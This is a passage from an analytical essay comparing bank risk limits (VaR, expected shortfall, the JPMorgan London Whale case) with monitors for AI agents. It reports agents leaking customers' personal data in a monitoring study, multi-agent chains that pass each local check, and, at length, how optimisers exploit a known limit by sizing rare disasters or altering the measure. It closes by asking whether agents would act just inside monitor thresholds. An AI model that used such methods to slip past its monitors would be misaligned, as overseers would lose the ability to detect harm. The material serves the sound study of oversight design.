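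In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict the harm a few steps ahead. In their opening example, an agent looks up customer feedback, saves it to a file, and e-mails a summary to its team as instructed, but the e-mail also contains customers' personal details. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules convert these into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For instance, an agent that reads passwords is at the elevated level, and if it then makes an irreversible network request, it moves to violated.

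From recorded runs, they estimated a table T of the probabilities that an agent moves from each level to each other level in one step. Raising the table to the power h, as a matrix, gives the chance of a violation within h steps for an agent now at level i:

P(violation within h steps) = [Tʰ] (row i, column "violated")

For an agent at the mild level, the chance is 13% for the next step, about 24% within two steps and 46% within five. The monitor intervenes when the chance crosses a threshold. It uses a separate table for each category of task, because the risks differ greatly between categories.

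Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment, for a total of 357 runs. They fitted the tables to 285 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation. The monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, judging each step with no memory of earlier ones, detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. Also showing Haiku the three most recent actions increased detection only to 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%.

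The monitor missed two violations and raised four false alarms, but the test was small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 83% to 99% for detection and from 5% to 27% for false alarms. The definition of a violation is crude because it depends on which tools an agent used, not on what it sent. An agent that read sensitive data and then emailed a properly redacted summary could count as a violator. The monitor also applied the same rules that had produced the labels, which gave it an advantage over a language model judging each action for itself.

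The type of task may explain most of the result. All 100 runs on communication tasks and 80 of the 100 on data handling ended in a violation, compared with six of the 157 on system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task would detect 97% of violations and raise false alarms on 12% of safe runs, which is about as accurate as the monitor. The monitor is more practical because it indicates when to intervene, and a firm cannot stop every agent that needs to write an e-mail.

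### Agents that each pass their checks

A harmful sequence can also run through several agents. One agent may have permission to read payroll records and to message a second agent, which may have permission to e-mail outsiders. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let payroll data leave the firm.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list such chains among the ways that local checks fail to protect the whole, and they simulated another in which no agent broke a rule. In the simulation, 200 automated components approved or refused credit for two groups of applicants. The groups were equally creditworthy, but one had thin credit files, which made estimates about its members less certain. Each component calculated

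score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

where λ is how heavily it penalised uncertainty. The local check required equal treatment of applicants with equal scores, and every component passed it on every decision. With uncertainty at 0.30 for one group and 0.65 for the other, the thin-file group's average score was lower by 0.35λ. The components became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses, so λ rose. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

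Monitoring the whole population kept the gap at 5.2 points by reducing the authority of some components when the gap exceeded 5. This aggregate monitoring detected harm that reviewing each decision would have missed, but only because somebody had chosen to compare approval rates by group. The simulation shows that such a failure is possible, not how common it is. The agents were formulas, as in the same researchers' test of drift monitors. The researchers also built in the rising caution and gave the containment rule an exact measure of the gap.

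Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, built 20 systems in which three language models discussed a person's income or credit risk until they agreed. They measured the gap in accuracy between predictions for men and predictions for women. In one income test, three models had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points individually and 13.3 or 13.6 points as a group, depending on how they exchanged views. Another group of three had smaller gaps together than any of its members had alone.

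The typical system was slightly less biased than its members, with an accuracy gap 3% smaller on income and 8% smaller on credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on income and 45% on credit. Some of this variation may be chance, because the tests covered only 488 and 763 people. Even so, a firm could not have predicted a whole system's gap by testing its members one at a time.

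In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents biased instructions. When every agent had the same bias, the system's bias exceeded the sum of the individual biases, much as the VaR of two loans can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs.

### What wider logging can fix

Firms can fix many of these gaps simply by recording more. They can send every tool call through one gateway and log both that a script ran and what it did. They can count actions by team, count risky combinations directly, and test whether a tool behaves as labeled. UBS could have exposed its partial hedges just as simply by reporting gross positions beside net ones.

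Sequences are harder to monitor because there are so many of them. With 50 kinds of action, there are 2,500 possible ordered pairs and more than 300 million possible sequences of five, so most harmless sequences will not appear in the baseline. Dhodapkar and Pishori avoid this problem by reducing an agent's history to 60 possible states, but they lose the content of the e-mail. A firm could log the content too, but judging each message would be action-level review.

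Other information never reaches the firm's systems. A log cannot show what an outsider does with a file after receiving it. The firm also cannot compare approval rates between groups if it does not know which group each applicant belongs to.

More data also does not guarantee a warning. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, UBS's systems generated a large volume of information but gave no early sign of the main risks. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that UBS later stopped including US mortgage positions in its daily VaR because it no longer considered VaR an adequate measure or a suitable control for such illiquid assets. A firm can likewise list the agent actions that its monitor does not cover as unmeasured, so that nobody reads missing data as zero risk. But taking positions out of VaR also lowers the figure, so it makes a bank safer only if something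 else, such as a nominal limit, controls those positions.

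## What an optimiser does with a risk limit

As far as its supervisor could tell, nobody at UBS set out to get around VaR when the bank built up its super senior positions. Economists have also worked out how a trader would deliberately exploit a risk limit. In most of their models, the bank knows the true probability of every outcome, so better estimates would not solve the problems they describe.

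### Protection for everything except the worst cases

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied a risk-averse investor, for whom each further dollar of loss hurts more than the last. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, and the investor tries to maximise the average score. The investor can buy any pattern of gains and losses at a market price. The VaR limit sets a floor that final wealth may fall below with a probability of at most, say, 1%.

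The investor's best response is to insure moderately bad outcomes, so that wealth ends exactly at the floor, and to leave the worst 1% uninsured. The limit restricts only how often wealth falls below the floor, so the cheapest way to comply is to leave uninsured the outcomes that are most expensive to insure. These are the worst outcomes, because people most want money in a crash, which makes a dollar that arrives only then expensive relative to its probability.

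One of the paper's illustrations has a floor at 90% of starting wealth, a one-year horizon, interest of 5% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. (The Sharpe ratio is an asset's expected return above interest, divided by its volatility.) Suppose the investor starts with 100 and has logarithmic utility. Wealth would end below 90 about 28% of the time without the limit, but does so only 1% of the time with it. In about 37% of outcomes, the limited investor ends with exactly 90. To pay for this, the investor gives up about 11% of final wealth in all other outcomes, including the worst. At the edge of the worst 1%, the investor has 40 instead of the 45 they would have had without the limit, and final wealth is never between 40 and 90.

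The limit therefore greatly reduces the number of losses but makes the largest ones larger. In the cases Basak and Shapiro calculated, the increase was modest, between 1% and 10% of the shortfall in the worst outcomes. It is more worrying that when wealth has fallen far enough to put the floor in doubt but could still recover, the investor buys more stocks than someone with no limit would, as a bet on getting back to 90.

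Basak and Shapiro proposed replacing the VaR limit with a limit on the present value of losses below the floor. An investor under this limit partly insures against the worst outcomes and never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than an unconstrained investor. In many of the cases they considered realistic, losses in the worst outcomes were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the proposed limit.

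Later models soften some of these conclusions. In *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, the possibility of sudden price jumps pushes the investor towards insuring every outcome, which reduces the problem. Basak and Shapiro also found that investors with VaR limits make falling markets more volatile, but Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, found that such investors tend to reduce volatility overall.

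### A trader who does not bear the disaster

The results are much worse if the trader cares little about how large a disaster is. Armstrong and Brigo (2017) point out in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* that a trader may lose only a job and a reputation even if the trading loss brings down the bank. To the trader, losing $10 billion is then hardly worse than losing $1 billion. Shareholders are in a similar position because limited liability caps their losses at what they invested.

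Armstrong and Brigo model this with an S-shaped utility function, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky had used to describe how people make choices. One example is

u(x) = √x for a gain of x, and u(−x) = −2√x for a loss of x

A loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, but each further dollar of loss hurts less than the last. A loss of 400 is only twice as painful as a loss of 100. The theorem covers any utility function in which the pain of large losses grows no faster than the loss raised to some power less than one. This includes the utility function of a trader whose pain is capped at a fixed amount.

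The market must be complete, meaning the trader can buy or sell any pattern of payoffs at a fixed price. There must also be no upper limit on the price of a dollar paid in a sufficiently bad outcome, relative to that outcome's probability. The Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, meets both conditions as long as the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate.

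Under these conditions, the trader can get as close as they like to the highest value the utility function allows, even with a cap on expected shortfall. VaR is never higher than expected shortfall at the same confidence level, so the same is true with a VaR limit.

The proof uses a bet that pays a fixed gain g almost always and loses a large amount D with a small probability d. Suppose the bank caps expected shortfall over the worst share t of outcomes at c. The bet meets the cap exactly when

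D = [t c + (t − d) g] / d

Let t be 2.5%, the cap 10 and the gain 5. If the disaster has a probability of 0.1%, D is 370. The worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of 0.1% in which the trader loses 370 and 2.4% in which the trader gains 5. The average loss is (0.1 × 370 − 2.4 × 5) / 2.5, which is 10. If the disaster has a probability of 0.01%, D is 3,745, and the average loss is (0.01 × 3,745 − 2.49 × 5) / 2.5, which is also 10.

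| | Disaster at 0.1% | Disaster at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Result at all other times | Gain of 5 | Gain of 5 |
| Result in the disaster | Loss of 370 | Loss of 3,745 |
| 97.5% VaR | No loss (gain of 5) | No loss (gain of 5) |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 10 | 10 |
| Average result | Gain of 4.6 | Gain of 4.6 |
| Average pain to the trader, using 2√loss | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Average squared loss | 137 | 1,403 |

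The second disaster is ten times as bad and a tenth as likely. It can bankrupt the bank where the first would only cause a bad year, but the trader's average pain falls by two-thirds. As the disaster becomes rarer and larger, that average shrinks towards zero, and the trader is left with the utility of the gain. A backtest would rarely detect the bet. If the bank repeated the first version every day for 250 trading days, it would have a 78% chance of never seeing the disaster. With the second version, the chance would be 97.5%.

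### The price of the disaster

The trader must also be able to afford the bet. A trader with no money to spend has to finance the gain of 5 by selling protection against the disaster, so the bet is possible only if buyers pay enough for that protection. Let m be the market price of a dollar in the disaster, divided by the disaster's true probability. If interest is zero, the trader breaks even when

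m = g / [t (g + c)]

For a gain of 5 this is 5 / (0.025 × 15), or about 13.3, so buyers must pay at least that many times the average cost of the protection. The multiple is the same for both versions of the bet. A larger gain requires a higher multiple, but never more than 1/t, which is 40. If the trader can sell protection against a disaster for more than 40 times its average cost, any gain is possible.

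In the Black–Scholes model with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and a one-year horizon, buyers would pay only about 3.6 times the probability for protection against the 0.1% disaster and 4.5 times for the 0.01% disaster, so the trader could afford neither bet in the table. The trader could reach a multiple of 13.3 in this market only with a disaster that has a probability of about 1 in 30 billion and a loss of about 11 billion, and nobody could credibly sell protection on that scale. Armstrong and Brigo accept that complete markets are an idealisation, and expect the "infinitely bad" outcomes of their theorem to be only very bad in practice.

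Armstrong and Brigo's later paper, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2020), tests the idea on more realistic markets. They show that in a market of assets with normally distributed returns, a cap on 99% expected shortfall fails only if the best available Sharpe ratio is above about 2.67, which they consider unrealistic over a year or less. They also examined options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that the answer depended heavily on how they modelled the probabilities. With some plausible models that gave large price moves a realistic frequency, expected shortfall failed even when it covered only a very small share of the worst outcomes. The danger therefore seems real for options traders, but much smaller for traders who can buy only ordinary stocks.

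### Why a larger position can pass the same test

The 2020 paper also identifies which property of expected shortfall is at fault. It is positive homogeneity, the requirement for a "coherent" measure that doubling a position should double its risk:

ρ(λX) = λ ρ(X) for any λ above zero

If a position has a measured risk of zero, so does any multiple of it. Suppose a bet has a 99.9% chance of gaining 5 and a 0.1% chance of losing 120. Its 97.5% expected shortfall is zero, because the rare loss exactly offsets the gains in the rest of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. A bet a thousand times larger can lose 120,000, and its expected shortfall is still zero.

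If the bet also costs nothing to enter, Armstrong and Brigo call it a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ is the risk measure. They prove that a limit based on a coherent measure fails to restrain a trader with limited liability exactly when the market contains such a bet. Tightening the limit does not help, because a bet with zero measured risk passes however low the limit is. In a complete market, such a bet exists for expected shortfall if there are outcomes in which the price of receiving a dollar is at least 1/t times the probability of those outcomes. At t = 2.5%, the multiple is again 40.

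Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, reach a similar conclusion without modelling the trader. They argue that any position that can lose money should become unacceptable if it is made large enough. Expected shortfall fails this test only for positions that make money on average, while VaR can also fail it for positions that don't. For example, a bet that gains 5 almost always and loses 10,000 with a probability of 0.1% loses about 5 on average. Its 97.5% VaR is a gain of 5, but its expected shortfall at the same level is a loss of 395. Expected shortfall is therefore an improvement on VaR, because a trader can evade it only with bets that are profitable on average.

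### Penalties that grow faster than the loss

Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting the average of a penalty that rises faster than the loss, such as the square of the loss. Economists call this a concave utility limit because the penalty comes from an ordinary risk-averse utility function, which is concave. In the table, the rarer disaster has ten times the average squared loss of the other, although both have the same expected shortfall.

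Suppose the bank caps the average squared loss at 2.5. A trader could then lose 10 with a probability of 2.5%, but only 50 with a probability of 0.1%, or 158 with a probability of 0.01%. A loss ten times as large must be a hundred times rarer. Selling protection against rarer disasters therefore raises less and less money unless its price, relative to the probability of the disaster, grows very quickly. In the Black–Scholes model it does not grow quickly enough, and the limit reduces the utility the trader can reach. Any exponent greater than one has the same effect in that model, so the penalty can be quite mild.

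The 2020 paper proves a stronger result for the simplest markets, where anyone can buy or sell any quantity of each asset on a fixed list at one price. In these markets, such a limit fails only if there is a true arbitrage, a bet that costs nothing, can make money and can never lose any.

Like expected shortfall, this limit misses any disaster that is absent from the bank's records and models.

### Limits that apply throughout trading

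The models so far apply the limit to the final result. Real banks calculate VaR at least daily, and a trader who must satisfy the limit every day has fewer ways around it. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, modelled the same kind of risk-averse investor as Basak and Shapiro, but with a bank that reapplied the VaR limit as conditions changed. The investor then always took less risk than an unconstrained investor, and extreme losses became less likely. Basak and Shapiro had reported that the pattern in their model persisted when the limit applied repeatedly, but they did not publish the details. Cuoco and colleagues attribute the earlier negative results to models that were static or inconsistent over time.

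Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, asked whether this also works on a trader with S-shaped utility. In their model the trader can hold only a stock and cash. At every moment the bank calculates the VaR or expected shortfall of the current position, assuming that the trader will keep it unchanged over a short period such as ten days. With interest at zero, a 99% VaR limit restrains the trader if and only if

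Sharpe ratio < 2.33 / √Δ

where Δ is the length of the period in years. For ten trading days out of 250, the right-hand side is 11.6, far above the Sharpe ratio of any ordinary stock.

This condition does not depend on the size of the limit, although the size determines how much the trader can hold. If the stock's expected return equals the interest rate, a ten-day VaR limit of $1 million allows a position of up to $8.6 million in a stock with an annual volatility of 25%. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an effective VaR limit is equivalent to a nominal limit, which caps the amount invested. The trader would sometimes need an enormous position just before the deadline to imitate the bet on a rare disaster with stock alone, and the cap prevents this.

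In the paper's examples, a trader whose account is in loss still gambles, taking the largest position the limit allows. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated how a risk-averse manager would value the trader's results as the limit on expected shortfall rose. With a small limit, the manager did slightly better than with none of the stock. But once the limit exceeded about 130% of the starting capital, the manager would have preferred the trader not to trade.

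This protection disappears if the trader can buy options and other derivatives. The trader can then choose a derivative that comfortably meets the cap on expected shortfall, hold it until market moves bring it close to the cap, and replace it with another like the first. At each check, the combined size and likelihood of a disaster can stay within the limit. The paper proves that the trader can reach any utility below the maximum this way, and will almost certainly need only a finite number of replacements. For such traders, Armstrong and colleagues suggest either concave utility limits at every check or stress tests.

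### Exploiting errors in the estimate

Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, observe that a trader often knows where the bank's estimates are wrong. The trader can then choose positions whose true VaR is higher than the bank's figure and take more risk than the limit was meant to allow. They tested three assumptions about how the trader behaves, and the estimated VaR was too low on average under each one, in some circumstances by a very large amount.

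The trader can take more risk than the limit allows without knowing which estimates are wrong. Suppose 50 positions each have a true VaR of $10 million, and the bank's estimates are correct on average but have independent errors of about 10%, roughly the accuracy of an estimate based on 50 days of normally distributed results. A trader who picks the position with the lowest estimate will find one at about $7.75 million. If the limit is $10 million, the trader can enlarge that position by 29%, which raises its true VaR to about $12.9 million. Anyone who searches for low measured risk will tend to find positions where the measurement is too low, and the bias grows with the number of positions to choose from.

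A bank that checked its estimates on randomly chosen portfolios would find no bias, because the bias comes from the trader's choice of portfolio. Ju and Pearson suggest using the typical size of the bias to correct the estimates. This correction depends on how the trader searches for portfolios, which the bank may not know.

### Conditions for the result

Armstrong and Brigo's result holds only if the optimiser's objective largely ignores the size of disasters, the optimiser knows the rule, and it has fine control over outcomes. None of these conditions is specific to finance, but that doesn't mean AI agents meet them.

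How far the optimiser will go depends mostly on its objective. If the trader felt losses in full proportion to their size, a loss of 370 with a probability of 0.1% would be about as unwelcome as a loss of 3,745 with a probability of 0.01%, so making the disaster rarer and larger would bring no benefit. Basak and Shapiro's investor, who fears large losses more than proportionally, still allows the worst losses to grow, but only slightly.

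A trader who knows the rule can fit the bet to it. Suppose the bank announced a cap on 97.5% expected shortfall but also secretly calculated the figure at 99.9%. At 99.9%, both bets in the table would show an expected shortfall of 370. A trader who learned of the second test could design a bet to pass it too, so the test helps only while it stays secret. In Ju and Pearson's example, the trader needs to know less, since a trader who can see the bank's estimates can profit from their errors without understanding them.

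Fine control means the ability to move losses out of the range that the rule measures and into an event of the right size and rarity. An options trader has much of this control, but a trader who holds only stocks under a continuous limit does not, because a larger position increases everyday losses along with the rare ones. Moving the losses must also bring some reward, such as the price buyers pay for crash protection. If protection sold for exactly its average cost, the trader in the example could not finance the gain of 5 and stay within the cap.

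## How traders and banks lowered their measured risk

A trader needs unusual market conditions to exploit a risk limit in the way economic theory describes, but bank staff had simpler methods. A bank calculates its own VaR, values its own positions, and decides what happens when a desk exceeds a limit. In 2012 one unit of JPMorgan Chase used its discretion over all three. Senate investigators later reviewed the unit's e-mails, spreadsheets, and recorded calls.

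### The London Whale

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its holdings included the synthetic credit portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Bruno Iksil traded the portfolio from London, and its positions became so large that other traders nicknamed him the "London Whale".

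According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio's net notional amount, which is the face value of its contracts after subtracting opposite positions, grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The growth began after the bank, trying to save capital, told the office in December 2011 to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The office would normally do this by selling risky positions. The traders instead bought contracts that would gain if companies' credit improved, to offset the ones they already held that would gain if it worsened. The two sets did not match closely, and the traders bought so many of the new contracts that the portfolio stopped being a hedge against bad times.

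In January the office's VaR exceeded both its own limit of $95 million and the limit for the whole bank. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The switch ended the breach without reducing the positions, and left room under the $95 million limit for about 44% more of the same positions.

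Analysts in the office had argued that the old model overstated the portfolio's risk. The bank's model reviewers knew the replacement had operational problems but let the office start using it before anyone had fixed them. Staff had to copy data by hand between spreadsheets, and some of the formulas were wrong.

JPMorgan Chase later found one error in its calculation of how much credit prices had moved. The designer had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is always twice the average, so the mistake halved every measured move and the volatility used to calculate VaR. For example, a rise from 100 to 110 would be measured as 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105). The bank did not establish how much of the fall in VaR came from this error.

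On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and raised the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

### How the traders valued the positions

Dealers in credit derivatives of this kind quote one price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell, so there is no single market price. The traders had usually valued their positions near the midpoint, but from late January they began to choose more favourable values within the quoted range.

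A small choice of this kind can hide a large loss on a large portfolio. Suppose dealers quote a contract at between 100 and 104, and a bank loses $50 million for each point that the value rises. Valuing the contract at 101 instead of 102 reduces the reported loss by $50 million, even though 101 is within the quoted range.

One of the traders tracked the difference between the office's values and the midpoints in a spreadsheet. By mid-March the difference had reached $432 million. An internal review in May found that midpoint values would have added $512 million to the losses at the end of March. The reviewers still considered the office's values acceptable under accounting rules. In July, after examining the traders' communications, the bank changed its position and restated its first-quarter results.

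In 2013 the Justice Department charged two of Iksil's colleagues with hiding more than half a billion dollars of losses. The Justice Department (2017) later asked a judge to dismiss the charges because, after reviewing Iksil's recent statements, it no longer believed it could rely on his testimony. The Securities and Exchange Commission then dropped its civil case against them, as Fox Business' *SEC to Drop Civil Charges Against Ex-J.P. Morgan 'London Whale' Traders* reported. No court has decided whether the two men committed fraud, but the Senate's figures for the valuation gap come from the bank's own records and do not depend on Iksil's testimony.

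Favourable valuations also weaken a backtest, because a trader who uses them to spread a loss over several weeks can avoid exceptions even if the VaR forecast is too low.

### The alarms that nobody acted on

The office had five kinds of risk limit or warning level, and the portfolio breached all of them. They covered VaR, two measures of how much the office would lose if credit conditions worsened, losses in stress tests, and losses already made. Between January and April the office breached its limits and advisories more than 330 times, or about four times per trading day. Many of these were probably repeated breaches of the same few limits. One of the credit measures exceeded its limit by more than 1,000% in April.

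Managers and risk staff received reports of the breaches but mostly ignored them or raised the limits. The portfolio lost $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March, even with the favourable valuations. On 23 March, the head of the office told the traders to stop trading. The portfolio had tripled in size by then, and it went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

In early March, another measure stood at $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss. This was the comprehensive risk measure, which regulators had recently introduced for credit portfolios. It estimates the loss that a bank has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year. A senior risk manager in the office wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage".

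The match between $6.3 billion and $6.2 billion is partly luck. If the measure had been accurate, a loss this large would be expected only once in a thousand years, so it was not a forecast that the bank would lose this amount. Still, the figure had risen steeply as the traders added positions, which was reason enough to examine the portfolio, whatever the analysts thought of the exact number.

### Three ways to lower a risk figure

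Three behaviours combined at JPMorgan Chase, and each calls for a different remedy.

A trader can choose positions whose risk VaR understates. UBS's super senior slices are the clearest example, since they added nothing to VaR. The evidence at JPMorgan Chase is weaker, because the old model did register the new positions and the office exceeded its limit. But the office offset one set of contracts with another, which worked only if the two moved together. If that relationship breaks down, such a portfolio is riskier than a risk model shows. A bank can guard against this with a nominal limit. For example, a $75 billion cap on net notional size would have stopped JPMorgan's portfolio at less than half the size it reached, whichever of the two models the bank used.

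Staff can also lower measured risk by changing the measure and leaving the positions alone. The new VaR model lowered the risk figure this way, and the favourable valuations similarly reduced the reported losses. The best protection is to have people with no stake in the result approve any change, and to run both models side by side for several months. A new model that halves the risk figure during a breach deserves more checking than usual, even if the people proposing it are sincere. JPMorgan Chase had an independent review group, but it let the office use the new model despite known faults.

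Managers can override the alarm without changing the positions or the measure. Better statistics do little to prevent this. The portfolio had already breached five kinds of risk limit, and it would probably have breached a sixth if there had been one. The bank had no rule that forced the desk to cut its positions after a breach unless someone outside the unit agreed otherwise. Even that rule might have failed, since the chief executive himself approved the higher VaR limit in January.

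The Senate report describes one bank, which investigators chose because it had lost billions. The report therefore cannot show how often banks lower their measured risk without suffering such a loss.

### Weak banks and later exceptions

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for the behaviour across the industry. They collected 497 quarterly observations of the VaR figures and exceptions that 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe published between 2002 and 2013. Nobody outside a bank can see its true VaR, so they used exceptions as a sign that the reported figure was too low. Exceptions are useful for this because a bank can take more risk without having more of them, as long as its reported VaR rises to match.

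They expected a bank to under-report its risk when its equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, was low. Raising new equity is expensive for a weak bank. A lower VaR immediately reduces the capital the bank needs, while any penalty for too many exceptions comes later.

A bank can underreport its VaR without raising its capital charge, even if it is penalized. Suppose its true ten-day VaR is $100 million, so its capital charge should be three times that, or $300 million. If it reports $80 million, the charge falls to $240 million. With normally distributed results, a VaR that is 20% too low produces about eight exceptions a year, which raises the Basel multiplier from 3 to 3.75 and the charge back to $300 million. The penalty only cancels the saving, and if markets stay calm there may be no penalty at all. This example leaves out the closer scrutiny the bank would face from its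 supervisor.

The main test was a regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another while allowing for other influences:

exceptions(i, t+1) = β × equity(i, t) + λ(i) + δ(t) + controls + error

Here i is the bank and t is the quarter. Equity is the logarithm of the bank's equity-to-assets ratio at the start of the quarter in which the exceptions occur. The term λ(i) accounts for lasting differences between banks, such as the skill of their modellers, and δ(t) accounts for anything that affected every bank in the same quarter, such as a market crash. The controls include the bank's size and profitability. The coefficient β shows whether a bank had more exceptions than usual when its equity was lower than usual, compared with other banks at the same time.

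A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity was associated with 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 a quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to reporting a VaR about 20% too low. Their estimate is plausible, because if results are normally distributed and exceptions rise by 1.17 from the 0.63 a quarter expected of a correct model, the VaR is about 18% too low.

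The effect was concentrated in banks with large trading businesses, which had the most capital to save. It was almost twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5% in a quarter, when new equity is harder to raise. Reported VaR also followed past market volatility less closely when a bank had low equity, which suggests that weak banks used their discretion over how to estimate volatility.

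### What happened at the penalty threshold

One innocent explanation for the main result is that some banks may have been badly prepared for the financial crisis, and so had outdated models and shrinking equity at the same time. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out using the boundary between the green and yellow zones in the Basel backtest.

A bank just inside the green zone has a strong reason to keep its VaR high, because another exception or two could bring extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. One more exception matters less to a bank already in the yellow zone, so the incentive to under-report should jump at the boundary. But the quality of a bank's model should not change suddenly between, say, three and four exceptions.

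They grouped the banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters. Banks with three or fewer could expect to end the next quarter in the green zone, and banks with four to eight could expect to end it in the yellow zone. The green group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and the yellow group averaged 2.38. Among only the banks with two to seven recent exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. Low equity also had a stronger effect in the yellow group.

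This test is less convincing than the regression. Only 24 observations fell in the yellow group, against 392 in the green, so a few bad quarters could account for much of the gap. Exceptions also come in clusters, as O'Brien and Szerszen found, and a bank that has just had five is likely to have more even if it reports honestly. Begley and colleagues say their results hold when they control for earlier exceptions. They also think a bank's model is unlikely to keep falling behind, because banks update their models often. But the forecasts O'Brien and Szerszen examined took months to adjust to the crisis.

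There is strong evidence that low equity preceded more exceptions. It is reasonable to infer that banks intended this, and the boundary test supports that inference but does not prove it.

### Which models weak banks chose

A bank can lower its VaR through choices that regulators allow. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, recorded three such choices at 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 and estimated how each affected the reported VaR.

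| Choice | Option with the higher reported VaR | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation method | Monte Carlo, compared with other methods such as historical simulation | 10% |
| Ten-day figure | Scaling up a one-day VaR, compared with calculating ten days directly | 13% |
| Length of data | More than the required one year, compared with the minimum | 50% |

These are their most cautious estimates. Outside volatile periods, the options with lower VaR did not lead to frequent exceptions, so a bank could hold less capital in most years without a penalty.

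Banks with low equity were on average 30% less likely to make what the paper calls conservative choices. They were less likely to use Monte Carlo simulation or more than a year of data, and avoiding either would have lowered their VaR. They were also less likely to calculate the ten-day figure directly, but by the paper's estimates, avoiding that would have raised their VaR. Only two of the three choices therefore fit the idea that weak banks were trying to save capital.

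A struggling bank might also choose historical simulation to save money on its systems. The method is simpler to run and to explain than Monte Carlo, and many banks adopted it during these years. Whatever the motive, banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting lower risk to the regulator, according to *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), a later version of the paper.

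### Banks that reported too much risk

Other evidence suggests that many banks overstated their VaR, which seems to contradict all this. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter between 2002 and 2006, a seventh of what a correct model would produce, and 0.15 between 2010 and 2013. Using daily data, Tran and Tran found in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* that seven large international banks systematically overstated VaR both before and after the crisis. During the crisis, some still overstated it, while others had too many exceptions. Fee income hides some exceptions, but it is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

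Tran and Tran blame poor models, because simple GARCH forecasts easily did better. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks in the green zone may also have overstated risk on purpose to stay clear of the yellow zone. Doing so would have tied up fairly little capital. In 2008 the capital charge based on VaR averaged 4.1% of the sample banks' tier-1 (core) capital. Cutting an overstated VaR by a fifth would have freed less than 1% of tier-1 capital at the average bank, and almost 3% at the bank with the largest charge, 13.3%.

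Banks can overstate VaR on average and still lower it when they are short of capital. If results are normally distributed, 0.09 exceptions a quarter means that VaR is about 28% too high. A bank that overstates VaR by that much and then cuts its figure by 20% still reports slightly more risk than it has. The table shows how many exceptions it should then expect in a quarter, first in a calm market and then if volatility doubles before either forecast adjusts.

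| | Usual VaR | VaR cut by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Calm market | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Volatility doubles | 4.3 | 7.3 |

In the calm market, the bank that cut its VaR still has fewer exceptions than the 0.63 a correct model would produce, so no backtest would reject its model. Once volatility doubles, the same cut adds three exceptions in a single quarter. The two bodies of evidence are therefore consistent with each other, and with the finding by Mariathasan and colleagues that less conservative models rarely led to penalties in normal times.

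The calculation also weakens one of Begley and colleagues' conclusions. They found that low equity had its largest effect on exceptions during market stress, with 4.35 extra exceptions per standard deviation in the last quarter of 2008, and concluded that banks under-report most when the whole system is in trouble. But in the table the bank cuts its VaR by the same 20% in both markets, and the cut adds about seven times as many exceptions in the volatile one. Banks may have under-reported more in 2008, or they may have under-reported by as much as before and had more exceptions because markets were more volatile.

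A measure that regularly overstates risk is also easier to dismiss. JPMorgan Chase's analysts may have been right that their old VaR model was too conservative for ordinary markets. But the margin they objected to protects a bank when volatility rises, and they removed it while the portfolio was growing.

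## Whether AI agents would act just inside a monitor's thresholds

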